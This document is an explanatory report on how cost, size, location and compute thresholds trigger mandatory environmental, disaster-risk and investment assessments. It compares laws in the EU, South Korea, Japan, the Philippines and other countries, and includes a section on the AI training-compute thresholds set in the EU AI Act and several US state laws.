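# Cost and compute thresholds that trigger mandatory impact assessment

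## What a threshold trigger is and what it is for

A threshold trigger is a legal rule under which a project that exceeds a stated number must undergo an assessment before it may go ahead. The number can be a construction budget, a site area, a generating capacity or a tonnage of dangerous material. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

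An impact assessment is a structured study, done before a project is approved, of the harm the project may do or suffer. An environmental impact assessment looks at effects on such things as people, wildlife, soil, water and air. A disaster-risk assessment covers floods, earthquakes, landslides and similar hazards that could threaten the project or that the project could make worse. Fisker, Kjellerup and colleagues (2017) describe the sequence in European law in *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects*, their guidance for the European Commission. The developer prepares a report. The authority consults the public and other official bodies, examines what it has received and writes a reasoned conclusion, and the decision on whether to grant permission must take that conclusion into account. The authority must complete this process before approving a project, but it can still approve one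 that it finds will do serious damage.

Full assessments take time and money, and most projects do not need one. Screening determines whether a particular project does. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), a guide to teaching environmental impact assessment, officials can screen most proposals in an hour or less, and the majority need no further study because they have few effects or none. A limited number, usually major projects, go on to a full study. Others get a smaller one, and for a few, officials need a preliminary study to decide how much assessment is required. A threshold trigger replaces most of that judgement by comparing a measure of the project, such as its cost or the amount of compute it uses, with a fixed limit.

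### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has five parts: a measure, a level, a unit, a moment and a duty. For example, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/337/EEC* (1985), the first European directive on environmental assessment, required an assessment for thermal power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more.

The threshold here is 300 megawatts of heat output, which is the energy the fuel releases, not the electricity the station sells. A plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity therefore reaches the threshold at only 120 megawatts of electrical output. Other kinds of project need other measures. Teaching material from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) gives the examples of megawatts for power stations, volume or tonnes for landfills, floor space for shopping centres, and kilometres for roads.

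The threshold applies to a single project, which the 1985 directive defined as the execution of construction works or of other installations or schemes, together with other interventions in the natural surroundings. This leaves room for argument about whether two 200-megawatt plants built by one company on neighbouring plots are one 400-megawatt project, which needs an assessment, or two 200-megawatt projects, which do not. Deliberately dividing a project so that each part falls below the threshold is called project splitting. Fisker and colleagues report that European judges have also ruled that renewing an airport's operating permit is not a project if nobody alters the site, but that demolition works can be.

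When a rule applies limits what it can measure, because a trigger can only use a quantity that somebody knows, or can estimate well, at that point. Under the directive, the rule applied before the authority gave consent, while the developer could still move the building or drop the plan. The drawings for a power station show its heat output at that stage, but not the number of people who will fall ill from its smoke.

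The duty is what crossing the threshold requires. In 1985 the developer had to supply at least a description of the project's site, design and size, the measures planned against significant harm, the data needed to assess the main effects, and a summary for non-specialists. Environmental authorities and the public then had to get a chance to comment, and the consenting authority had to take the results into consideration. A duty can be much lighter, such as a short notice to a regulator. The level is hard to judge without knowing the duty, because a low threshold that makes thousands of developers fill in a form may be less of a burden than a high one whose duty takes each of fifty developers a year to meet.

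### Three ways to screen

Instead of using a fixed number to decide which projects to assess, a law can list types of project or leave the decision to an official who examines each proposal.

With a fixed number, developers can usually tell from their own plans whether a project needs an impact assessment before they have spent much on those plans. Two officials who apply the rule to the same plans should agree, and screening takes minutes. The result is less accurate, though, because it depends only on the quantity the rule counts and on nothing else about the project.

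A list of project types can trigger an assessment without any measurement. The 1985 directive required one for all installations designed solely for the permanent storage or final disposal of radioactive waste, whatever their size, and for all integrated chemical installations. Such a list is about as quick and predictable to apply as a numerical threshold, unless somebody disputes which type a project belongs to. Some biogas and biofuel projects, for example, fit more than one category in European law. A list is less accurate when projects of the same type differ widely, so legislators often attach numbers to the entries. The 1985 list set a different level for each use of asbestos: more than 20,000 tonnes of finished products a year for asbestos cement, more than 50 tonnes for friction material such as brake linings, and more than 200 tonnes of asbestos a year for other uses. Lists also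 become outdated, because they contain only the kinds of project their drafters had thought of. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* advises a preliminary study for proposals that involve a new technology.

In case-by-case screening, an official considers the individual project and its location, including what stands nearby, how much more pollution the area can absorb, and what other projects are under way. Fisker and colleagues judge that this takes better account of local conditions but generally requires more time and staff. European law gives the authority up to 90 days from receipt of the developer's information, and longer in exceptional cases. Until the authority decides, developers cannot be sure whether they will need an assessment. The method is also less accurate in practice than it should be, because a good judgement requires a lot of information about the surroundings, which seldom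 exists early in a project. The manual therefore recommends that officials be able to move a project up or down a category when they learn more.

Most systems mix the three. Fisker and colleagues describe a "traffic light" arrangement, in which projects above an upper number always need an assessment, projects below a lower number never do, and officials examine those in between. This leaves officials more time for the doubtful cases. After changes in 2011, Dutch law required an assessment for thermal power stations of at least 300 megawatts and a screening decision for smaller ones of at least 20 megawatts.

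### Missed cases and needless cases

Lawmakers care about danger, which is hard to measure before a project exists. Size is easy to measure, so the law uses it as a proxy for danger. The proxy is useful only to the extent that size and danger are correlated.

Suppose a country requires a disaster-risk assessment for every construction project that costs more than $50 million. A farming cooperative plans a small earth dam for $6 million, in a valley directly above a town. A retailer plans a $90 million warehouse on flat, dry, stable ground with no neighbours. The rule requires an assessment for the warehouse but not for the dam. The dam is a missed case, which is a dangerous project that the trigger leaves out. The warehouse is a needless case, which is a harmless project that the trigger includes.

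Changing the threshold does not help. A $5 million threshold covers the dam, but it also covers the warehouse and a great many schools and car parks. A $100 million threshold covers neither the dam nor the warehouse. Because the harmless project costs more than the dangerous one, any cost threshold low enough to cover the dam also covers the warehouse. A different measure might separate them, such as the volume of water a structure holds back or the number of people who live below it, though neither would work for a chemical store.

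A project that falls below a threshold can still do serious harm, and Fisker and colleagues call missing such cases the "one obvious disadvantage" of thresholds. The *EIA Training Resource Manual* notes that a low hydropower dam would not normally merit a full assessment, but that officials may need to reclassify it if it stands near a valued ecosystem, displaces vulnerable people or is one of a series. The European Court of Justice has held that a member state may not set its thresholds by size alone and must also consider location and the directive's other criteria.

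Needless assessments are also more visible than missed ones. A developer who pays for a needless assessment may well complain to a minister, but nobody hears of a missed case until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then. A regulator who relies on complaints will therefore tend to conclude that the threshold is too low.

### Origins

Impact assessment entered law without numerical thresholds. The US Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970) required federal agencies to write a detailed statement on all "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", covering unavoidable harm and alternatives. Congress put no figure on "major" or "significantly", so agencies and courts had to interpret them. According to the Clinton White House's *Environmental Quality* report, the Act had by then served as a model for more than 25 states and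 nearly 90 countries. When the European Community adopted impact assessment in 1985, the Council also worried that differences between national assessment laws would distort competition. To set common rules on which projects to assess, it wrote two lists. The first named nine classes of project that always needed an assessment, several with numerical thresholds. The second was much longer, included dams of every size, and let each member state decide which projects to assess, using thresholds if it wished. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), which replaced the 1985 text, keeps both lists.

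### Training runs and FLOP

Threshold triggers for AI apply to models. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers expose the model to data and repeatedly adjust the parameters, which gives the model its abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

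A total in FLOP is easily confused with a speed in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training when they wrote, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds).

The numbers in the AI laws are larger. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, would take about 53,000 of those chips running at full speed for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. In practice it takes more, because chips do not sustain their rated speed in a real training run. 10^26 is ten times as large, or about 10,000 chips for a year. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is at five times the lower threshold and half the upper one. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, by Heim and Koessler's figures, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about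 20 months.

Several US state laws use a training compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to define a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

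Lawmakers wanted a number because the trigger has to work before a model's abilities are fully known. An engineer can estimate a power station's emissions from the plans, but developers do not know in advance everything that a model will be able to do. *Recital 111*, as the European Commission publishes it, accepts that a model's full range of abilities may become clear only after its release, and it adopts compute as one way to approximate them. Developers can tell before training ends that they will cross the threshold because they have to reserve compute before they start, as the next recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out. There is also evidence that compute tracks capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites scaling laws, which are statistical patterns showing that models have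 tended to become more capable as their training compute grew.

They also report that the link has weakened. Part of newer models' ability comes from extra computation when they answer a question, or from training data generated by other models, and frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. Heim and Koessler had already called compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for its risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should examine, and generally base the choice of safeguards on tests of the model itself. To cover models the threshold misses, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the line and apply the same duties to it if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line.

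## How disaster-risk and environmental laws decide which projects are assessed

### South Korea's disaster impact assessment

Most countries that study how a new project might cause a disaster or be affected by one do so within an environmental impact assessment. South Korea has a separate disaster impact assessment under its Countermeasures Against Natural Disasters Act and has used a numerical threshold since the 1990s.

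A project needs the assessment if its type is on the official list and it is large enough. *Improving Disaster Risk Management According to Development Projects* (2021), a study from Korea's National Disaster Management Research Institute and Bucheon University, counts 106 types as of 2018. Of these, 47 are administrative plans, such as urban plans, and 59 are development projects, such as roads. Size is measured by site area for most projects and by length for long, narrow works.

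Sites of 5,000 to 50,000 square metres require a small-scale assessment, and larger sites require a full one, according to Song and Jung's case study of flood estimates for small catchments, *소규모유역 첨두홍수량 산정시 적용된 매개변수 사례 연구*. For works measured by length, the corresponding limits are 2 and 10 kilometres.

A developer who wants to build housing on a hillside site of 60,000 square metres must first produce a report. The official guidelines cover rivers, heavy rain, slopes, ground, coast, wind and a category for everything else. For this site, most of the report would deal with how much more rain runs off once roofs and roads replace soil, how much sediment the works release, and whether the cut slopes could collapse. The developer submits the report to the agency that approves the project, and the agency must consult another body, usually a government department. That body convenes a committee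 of specialists, at least five of whom review each report, and has 30 days to return the result. The developer may not start building until the result is returned. The usual outcome is a physical measure such as a detention pond, which holds storm water and releases it slowly.

The Asian Disaster Reduction Center describes a national rule that first required assessments for projects of 300,000 square metres or more, while cities and provinces ran their own versions for sites between 150,000 and 300,000. By November 2004, 186 development plans had gone through the programme. From 2005, a new version lowered the threshold to 5,000 square metres and covered many more types of project. *Improving Disaster Risk Management According to Development Projects* counts 636 assessments under the old version and 38,709 under the new one. Part of the increase came from a government policy of moving public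 institutions to the provinces, which set off a building boom there, but the lower threshold clearly mattered too. Between 2015 and 2017, officials handled 8,940 assessments of projects measured by area, and only 2,008 of those sites were larger than 50,000 square metres. At least 77% of these assessments therefore concerned sites below the old national threshold.

The system now handles about 3,000 assessments a year, and the study concludes that it has become perfunctory. In 96% of cases from 2015 to 2017, the reviewers sent written comments and never met. Small regions struggle to find enough experts, so some reviewers have only the basic qualifications. Almost every project went ahead: 41% passed as submitted, 58% passed after additions or revisions, and 1% had to be rewritten. The 58% is harder to interpret than the study suggests. It shows that reviewers often asked for changes, but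 not whether those changes improved the projects themselves, such as their drainage, or only the paperwork. Enforcement is also weak. The authorities can halt construction if a developer ignores the agreed measures and the risk is serious, but they had never done so at the time of the study.

A low threshold also causes a technical problem, because the usual flood calculation needs the most correction for small projects like those the 2005 change brought in. Engineers estimate peak flow partly from how long rain takes to travel across the catchment to its outlet. On a very small site, rain reaches the outlet almost at once, and Song and Jung explain that the standard formulas then overestimate the flood. Engineers compensate by adding a fixed inflow time or adjusting how quickly the catchment responds in the model.

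### A flood in Ulsan

In 2016, Typhoon Chaba flooded the Taehwa Market district of Ulsan, South Korea, to depths of 0.2 to 1.6 metres, causing more than ten casualties and damaging over 3,000 vehicles. *Improving Disaster Risk Management According to Development Projects* traces part of the flooding to two developments upstream. One, a new district for relocated public institutions, underwent a disaster impact assessment in 2008, and its developers built a stormwater detention facility as a result. The other, a housing district, was legally subject to assessment but never had one.

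The housing district was above the threshold, so a lower number would have made no difference. Somebody had to notice that the assessment was missing and refuse approval until it was done. The assessment that did take place dealt mainly with the development site, because officials had no flood-risk map for the low-lying market downstream, and it produced no warning system for the people there. Warnings could have reduced the casualties, but even a good assessment might not have kept the market dry, because rainfall that heavy was expected less than once in 500 years and was well beyond what drainage works are normally built for.

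The study also found 90 assessments from 2015 to 2017 for projects below the legal minimum of 5,000 square metres or 2 kilometres, and it treats them as a sign that people don't follow the rules. They are under 1% of the total, and assessing a project unnecessarily is a much smaller failure than skipping a required assessment. The Ulsan housing district was built without an assessment, and the number of other such developments can't be counted from official records of completed assessments.

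### Laws that name the danger or the place

Indonesia and Colombia require disaster-risk studies without setting a numerical threshold. Article 40 of Indonesia's Law 24 of 2007 requires a disaster risk analysis for development that carries a high risk of causing a disaster. The law sets no area, cost or capacity above which the risk counts as high. The national disaster agency sets the requirements for the analysis, and a government official must approve it. Under Article 75, anyone who negligently carries out a high-risk development without the analysis faces three to six years in prison and a fine if a disaster results. The developer of a borderline project therefore has to guess whether a court would consider it high-risk after a disaster.

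Article 42 of Colombia's Law 1523 of 2012 imposes a broader duty. It covers public and private bodies that provide public services, carry out major civil works, or run industrial or other activities that could create a disaster risk for society. The law sets no figure for "major", and the national disaster-risk unit can add other bodies. Each body must analyse how natural events could affect its infrastructure and how that infrastructure could harm the surrounding area, either in ordinary operation or if damaged. It must then take measures to reduce the risk and draw up an emergency plan. Article 38 also requires a disaster-risk analysis for every public investment project that affects the territory, with a level of detail that depends on the project's complexity and nature. In effect, Colombia adjusts the analysis to the project's size, while other countries use size to decide whether an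 assessment is required. For example, a village footbridge and a motorway viaduct both need an analysis, but the footbridge's can be very short.

A law can also require assessment of projects in dangerous places. *環評法規及案例分享* (賀, 2026), a presentation by an environment ministry official, describes a rule for solar power plants that Taiwan added in November 2025. A solar plant needs an environmental impact assessment, whatever its capacity, if it is in an area officially classed as prone to landslides, an important wetland, a wildlife habitat or one of several other kinds of protected land. The rule is about as predictable as a capacity threshold because the developer only has to check a map, and unlike a capacity threshold, it takes account of the ground under the project. But it depends on somebody having drawn the map, and the officials in Ulsan had no such map of flood risk.

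Bangladesh's 2022 guidelines for public projects require a feasibility study for investment projects that cost more than 500 million taka (about $4 million), but this threshold is not specific to disaster risk. Disaster risk is a newer concern in this process. *Addressing Climate Risks in Project Planning Budgeting* (Perveen, 2023) recommends screening for climate and disaster risk to estimate a project's possible losses and find ways to adapt it. The Daily Star reports that the country's Planning Commission has developed disaster impact assessment tools and a risk-information platform for this purpose. At the event the newspaper covered, a project director cited a study that put losses from waterlogging in Khatunganj, part of the port city of Chattogram, at 500 million taka a year, equal to the feasibility-study threshold.

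### Cost thresholds in public investment review

Cost thresholds are best suited to public finance. A government about to spend a lot on a project wants to know whether it is worth the money, and the budget request already includes the cost, which the government can use to decide which projects to examine.

In the Philippines, the Investment Coordination Committee reviews major projects before they go to a council chaired by the president. Soon after Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016, the government raised the threshold for review from 1 billion pesos to 5 billion to clear a backlog and give departments more freedom. The next year the committee halved it to 2.5 billion, as SunStar reported. In October 2025 it returned to 5 billion, or about $85 million, according to BusinessWorld's *Gov’t raises ICC review threshold to P5B, expands oversight to PPP projects*.

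The 2025 change also widened the review. Projects that use foreign loans now need it regardless of cost, and the committee also covers public-private partnerships, in which a company finances or runs public infrastructure. A project funded from the national budget needs it only if it exceeds 5 billion pesos. Two identical bridges below that threshold can therefore be treated differently if one is built with a Japanese loan and the other with tax money. This makes sense if the purpose is to control debt, since a foreign loan must be repaid even if the project fails, but the source of funding has no bearing on whether a bridge will withstand an earthquake.

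The reform was a response to a scandal over flood-control spending, in which people had used loopholes to keep projects away from the committee. The government now groups flood works by river basin when it adds up their cost. Neither the 2017 nor the 2025 threshold depends on how dangerous a project is, and the reports of both changes mention no required hazard study. A project below the 2017 threshold still needed approved performance indicators and a certificate that it fitted the national development plan and the agency's mandate, but these documents would not show what would happen if, for example, a flood wall failed.

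Environmental assessment in the Philippines is a separate system with a different test. A bill before the House of Representatives, which the Department of Environment and Natural Resources (DENR) circulated with its *Invitation to Committee Meeting on the Unnumbered Substitute Bill* (2024), would require an assessment for "critical" projects. The department would decide which projects are critical based on their nature, location and potential for harm. The bill lists heavy industry and major infrastructure as examples and sets no minimum cost for them.

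South Korea's preliminary feasibility study works much like the Philippine review. Article 38 of the National Finance Act has long required one for new projects that cost at least 50 billion won (about $35 million) in total and receive at least 30 billion from the national government. A 60-billion-won project with 20 billion of national money is therefore exempt. In August 2025, the government announced a plan to raise the thresholds for infrastructure to 100 billion won in total cost and 50 billion in national funding. The study examines economic return, policy considerations and the balance between regions. Local governments put their own projects through a separate investment review, which has its own rules on coverage and exclusions. KRILA's *지방재정 투자심사 및 타당성조사 매뉴얼* (2024) is the manual for that review.

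The feasibility study does not replace the disaster impact assessment, and a project may need only one of them. A 3-kilometre road that costs 40 billion won is too cheap to need a feasibility study but long enough to need a small-scale disaster assessment. A museum that costs 70 billion won, mostly from the national budget, needs a feasibility study, but if its plot is only 4,000 square metres, it is too small to need a disaster assessment. The requirements differ because one law protects the budget and the other protects people from floods and landslides.

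Urgent disaster repairs can be exempt from both economic and environmental review. The National Finance Act exempts disaster recovery that cannot wait from the feasibility study. A decree that took effect in February 2025 sets out the procedure for an environmental exemption, The Asia Business Daily reports. In a declared special disaster area, recovery work can begin without an environmental impact assessment once the interior minister submits documents and consults the environment ministry. This exemption is sensible when a village has lost its bridge, for example, but it also means lighter checks in areas that have just had a disaster, where another is often likely.

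### The European Union's two lists

European environmental law relies on physical size. The current directive, which the EU substantially revised in 2014, has many more numbers in its two lists than the 1985 text had. Apart from the 300-megawatt power station, the thresholds in Annex I, the list of projects that always need an assessment, include:

- dams that hold back more than 10 million cubic metres of new or additional water
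- new roads with four or more lanes and a continuous length of at least 10 kilometres
- airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres
- quarries and open-cast mines with a surface of more than 25 hectares
- pig farms with more than 3,000 places for pigs over 30 kilograms

Annex I includes a road of exactly 10 kilometres but not a dam that holds exactly 10 million cubic metres. The dam entry counts only "new or additional" water, so raising an existing dam to hold 12 million cubic metres instead of 9 million counts as 3 million, and the project falls outside Annex I.

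Member states decide whether to require assessments for projects in Annex II, which covers smaller versions of many Annex I projects and types that Annex I leaves out, such as holiday villages and wind farms. The criteria in Annex III cover the project itself, its location, and its possible effects, including how likely, severe and reversible they are. Since the 2014 revision, the criteria have also included the risk of major accidents and disasters, including those caused by climate change.

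Suppose two companies each plan a dam above a town in the same European country. One reservoir will hold 10.4 million cubic metres and the other 9.6 million. If either dam failed, water would flood the valley, and the 8% difference in volume would hardly matter to the people there.

The company with the larger dam knows from its first drawings that it needs an assessment. It can ask the authority what the report should cover, and then must hire competent experts to write it. In the report, the company must describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and, since the 2014 revision, the significant effects that could follow if an accident or disaster struck the dam. The public then gets at least 30 days to comment before the authority writes its reasoned conclusion and decides whether to permit the dam.

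The company with the smaller dam starts with a much shorter document, which describes the project, its location and its likely significant effects. The company can also describe features meant to prevent harm, such as a spillway large enough for a very rare flood. The authority compares this information with the criteria in Annex III and normally has 90 days to decide. If the town below seems to be at significant risk, the company must produce the same full report as its competitor. If the authority decides no assessment is necessary, it must publish its main reasons, including any protective features it relied on, and the dam then needs only the country's ordinary permits. If a member state had set its own lower threshold at, say, 1 million cubic metres, it would still have to examine this dam but might never examine one that held 900,000.

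A dam above the 10-million threshold must be assessed, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. For a smaller dam, an official has to be persuaded that an assessment is needed, based on a document that the developer wrote. A careful authority would probably assess both dams in this example, but one that is busy or under pressure to approve projects quickly might not.

National law implements the two annexes. In Scotland, for instance, a Schedule 1 development always needs an assessment. A Schedule 2 development needs one only if factors such as its nature, size or location make significant effects likely, according to *EIA Procedure*, a comparison of national laws by the Environmental Law Alliance Worldwide (ELAW).

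### How Japan sets a lower line

Japan's national law has a lower limit, unlike Annex II of the European directive. According to Nagano Prefecture's summary, the law divides projects into two classes. Class 1 projects always go through assessment, and the responsible minister decides whether class 2 projects do. Both classes include only projects that the national government carries out or licenses.

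For roads, dams, hydropower plants and runways, class 2 begins at 75% of the class 1 threshold. Fukuoka Prefecture's *環境影響評価法及び条例の対象事業*, a table of national and prefectural rules, gives 10 kilometres as the class 1 threshold for a four-lane national road and 7.5 kilometres for class 2. The figures are 100 and 75 hectares for dams, 30 and 22.5 megawatts for hydropower plants, and 2,500 and 1,875 metres for runways. The minister therefore examines only projects close to the class 1 threshold, and the national law does not cover a road of 7 kilometres.

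Fukuoka fills part of the gap with its own ordinance, which starts at about half the national class 1 threshold for many types of project: 5 kilometres for the same road, 50 hectares for a dam and 15 megawatts for a hydropower plant. For wind farms it starts at 5 megawatts, a tenth of the national class 1 threshold of 50. A developer in Fukuoka with a 7-kilometre road deals with the prefecture, one with a 9-kilometre road has to wait for the minister's decision, and one with an 11-kilometre road can start the assessment at once.

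Japan measures dams by the area of the reservoir and the EU measures them by volume, so the same dam may need an assessment under one system but not the other. The European reservoir of 10.4 million cubic metres would cover 104 hectares if it were 10 metres deep on average, and would need an assessment under Japan's national law. In a steeper valley, with an average depth of 20 metres, the same volume of water above the town would cover only 52 hectares, so the national law would not apply and only Fukuoka's ordinance would.

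### Recent lists in Rwanda and Laos

Rwanda replaced its 2019 list of projects requiring assessment with a ministerial order of 19 August 2025. The order adds social effects, such as resettlement and working conditions, to the environmental ones. The New Times reports that a building open to the public or used for housing, commerce or administration needs a full assessment if it meets any one of several criteria. These include room for more than 500 people, a total floor area of more than 1,500 square metres, and a height of at least four storeys above the ground floor for housing or three for other buildings. Health facilities and warehouses for hazardous materials are listed without a size threshold.

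A project that meets any one criterion needs a full assessment, even if it is small in other respects. A block of flats with five floors of 240 square metres each needs one because of its height, although its total area is only 1,200 square metres. A single-storey hall of 1,000 square metres needs one if it can hold 600 people. The capacity rule is unusual among the measures in these laws because it is based on how many people could be hurt, although it covers only those inside the building and not those who live next to it. The drawback is that the thresholds are low enough to include a lot of ordinary construction. The order does allow a lighter, partial assessment, which an individual practitioner may carry out, whereas a full one requires a licensed firm.

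The United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision on the List of Investment Project Activities Conducting Environmental Impact Assessment* summarises Laos's list, which covers energy, mining, oil and gas, manufacturing, infrastructure and farming. A hydropower plant of more than 5 megawatts needs an environmental impact assessment, and its developer must also prepare plans to reduce and monitor the harm. The 5-megawatt threshold is a third of Fukuoka's and a sixth of Japan's national class 1 threshold. A 12-megawatt plant would need an assessment in Laos, but its capacity would not trigger one in Fukuoka, although the size of its reservoir might. The threshold matters more in Laos than it would in most countries because Laos has built much of its economy on selling hydroelectric power to its neighbours.

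### How common cost triggers are

Pure cost triggers are rare in environmental and disaster-risk law but common in public investment review. South Korea's disaster assessment, the EU directive, and the Japanese, Rwandan and Lao lists all use physical measures, project types or both. ELAW's records for the Maldives, Ecuador and Scotland show lists of project types and a test of likely significant effects, but no cost threshold. Projects that are not on the lists still need a smaller study or a management plan in the Maldives, and a factsheet that officials check in Ecuador.

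Few environmental laws have relied on a project's cost to decide whether it must be assessed. Pakistan's federal regulations of 2000 did so for some projects, requiring a full environmental assessment for major roads that cost 50 million rupees or more and water supply schemes that cost 25 million or more. The same regulations used megawatts for hydropower and storage volume for dams.

| Rule | Measure | Level | Duty | Who decides |
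|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, disaster impact assessment | Site area or length | Small-scale from 5,000 m² or 2 km; full from 50,000 m² or 10 km | Hazard report and expert review | Approving agency, after consultation |
| Indonesia, Law 24 of 2007 | High risk of causing a disaster | No number | Disaster risk analysis | Government official, under the disaster agency's requirements |
| Colombia, Law 1523 of 2012, Article 42 | Major works or risky activities | No number | Risk analysis, protective measures and emergency plan | The operator; the national disaster-risk unit can add others |
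| Taiwan, solar plants | Location | Inside a listed area, such as landslide-prone land | Environmental impact assessment | Environmental authority |
| Philippines, investment review | Cost and source of funds | Over 5 billion pesos; any cost with a foreign loan | Review of the investment | Investment Coordination Committee and the president's council |
| South Korea, preliminary feasibility study | Total cost and national share | 50 billion won, with 30 billion from the state; increase for infrastructure announced in 2025 | Economic and policy study | Budget ministry |
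| EU, Annex I dam | Volume of water | Over 10 million m³ | Full environmental impact assessment | National permitting authority |
| EU, Annex II dam | Annex III criteria or a national threshold | Set by each member state | Screening, then a full assessment if needed | National permitting authority |
| Japan, four-lane national road | Length | Always from 10 km; minister decides from 7.5 km | Environmental impact assessment | Responsible minister |
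| Rwanda, buildings | Capacity, floor area, height or type | Over 500 people, over 1,500 m², or enough storeys | Full environmental and social assessment | Authorising body |
| Laos, hydropower | Generating capacity | Over 5 MW | Environmental impact assessment and monitoring plan | Environmental authority |

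## Choosing what to measure

Changing a threshold's level cannot fix a bad measure, as the cheap dam and the expensive warehouse showed. Drafters therefore need to choose the measure before they set the level, and five tests can help.

### Five tests

A measure should correlate with harm. Drafters can check this by ranking past projects by the proposed measure and seeing whether those that killed people or destroyed property come near the top. If the harmful projects are scattered through the ranking, no threshold will separate them from the rest. It also helps if the measured quantity causes the harm. Ten tonnes of chlorine endanger more people than one tonne because more gas can escape, whereas a large budget does not itself cause injury but tends to accompany a large project.

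The developer must know the number before work begins. Cost is weak in this respect because it is only an estimate until the last invoice arrives, and estimates for big projects are often too low.

The number should be easy to check. An official can measure a site on a map in minutes, but to check a cost they need contracts, accounts, and a rule on whether land, design fees, machinery and taxes count.

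A threshold should measure something that is hard to reduce without also reducing the danger. A company that cuts its chlorine store from 12 tonnes to 9 to escape a 10-tonne limit makes its neighbours somewhat safer. But a builder can get below a cost limit by leaving out a retaining wall, which makes the neighbours less safe, or by moving the design fees into a separate contract, which doesn't affect their safety.

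The measure should also keep its meaning over time. If prices rise by 7% a year, a cost threshold loses half its real value in about ten years and covers smaller and smaller projects. Inflation doesn't affect thresholds set in kilometres or tonnes, but new technology can change how much harm each unit does. The same is true of training compute.

No measure passes every test. Expected harm would be the most accurate one, but estimating it is the purpose of the assessment.

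### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists usually divide risk into three parts. Hazard is the damaging event, such as a flood, a landslide or a gas leak, with its likelihood and strength. Exposure is the people, buildings and services in its path. Vulnerability is how badly they would suffer if it reached them, which depends on such things as the strength of the walls and whether anyone can warn the people inside. A common shorthand multiplies the three:

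risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Suppose a town builds two schools for $20 million each. Both hold 600 people and are full for about a fifth of the hours in a year. One stands at the foot of a steep, wet slope, where a landslide reaches the site once in 200 years on average. The other stands on firm ground well away from the slope, where the figure is once in 20,000 years. If a landslide would kill a fifth of the people inside, the expected number of deaths a year at the first school is:

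1/200 × (600 × 1/5) × 1/5 = 0.12

That means no deaths in almost every year and about 120 in a year when the slope fails during lessons. The expected number of deaths at the second school is 100 times lower, at 0.0012, but a cost threshold treats the two schools the same.

Suppose a farmer spends $300,000 on an access track across a hillside above a village, where 800 people are at home at any given time. The cut weakens the slope and sends rainwater into it, which raises the yearly chance of a landslide from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If a landslide would kill a tenth of the people below, expected deaths rise from 0.08 a year to 0.8. The track adds six times as much risk as the dangerous school, at 1.5% of the school's cost.

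Cost is a reasonable first guess at what a project and its users could lose, because an expensive building is more property to lose and a hospital or waterworks that costs more usually serves more people. It is a poor guide to the harm a project could do to others. The farmer's budget, for example, doesn't include harm to the villagers below the track. Cost also misses failures that spread. Replacing a burnt-out electricity substation might cost $2 million, but the loss is much greater if a hospital and the town's water pumps depend on it.

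Slope, soil and location affect cost only indirectly, mostly through the price of foundations and drainage. Only a careful developer pays for these, so a higher cost can even mean a safer project. With a threshold of $50 million, a $49 million development on a hillside is exempt from assessment, but adding a $2 million retaining wall would make assessment mandatory.

### Cost, size, quantity and place

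The main alternatives to cost are physical size, the quantity of dangerous material, and the sensitivity of the location, each of which reflects a different part of the risk.

| Test | Cost | Physical size | Quantity of dangerous material | Sensitivity of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the risk it reflects | Property and users exposed | Exposure; for some projects, strength of the hazard | Strength of the hazard | Likelihood of the hazard, or people nearby |
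| Known before work begins | As an estimate | Yes, from the drawings | Yes, as a planned maximum | Yes, if a map exists |
| Ease of checking | Needs accounts | Needs drawings or a visit | Needs stock records and inspections | Quick, once somebody has paid for the map |
| How a developer can escape | Relabel costs or cut safety features | Trim the design | Store less | Build elsewhere |
| Change over time | Inflation erodes it | Little | Little, if the list of substances is current | Towns grow and hazards shift |

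A size threshold works best when it measures what causes the damage, such as the amount of water behind a dam. Site area is a weaker measure because a large, flat car park can be safer than a small quarry. Location criteria can cover small projects in sensitive places that a size threshold would miss. According to Hapuarachchi's doctoral thesis, *Effectiveness of Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) in addressing development-induced disasters* (2014), Sri Lanka's rules disregard the size of a listed type of project if it is in a sensitive area. These areas include officially declared flood areas, erodible land, and land within 60 metres of the bank of a public stream more than 25 metres wide.

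### The Seveso rule

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, classifies sites by the quantity of dangerous material they hold. It sets two limits for each substance, in tonnes. A site becomes a lower-tier establishment at the first limit and an upper-tier establishment at the second. Sites must count the largest quantity that is present, or likely to be, at any one time, so a warehouse that fills up every spring must count its spring stock.

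The directive names 48 substances or groups of substances and sets limits by type of hazard for the rest. If a substance falls under both, its named limits apply. The lower-tier and upper-tier limits are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 for ammonia, and 2,500 and 25,000 for petrol and similar fuels. For phosgene, a chemical weapon in the First World War, they are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes. One tonne of phosgene therefore counts as much towards the lower tier as about 8,300 tonnes of petrol.

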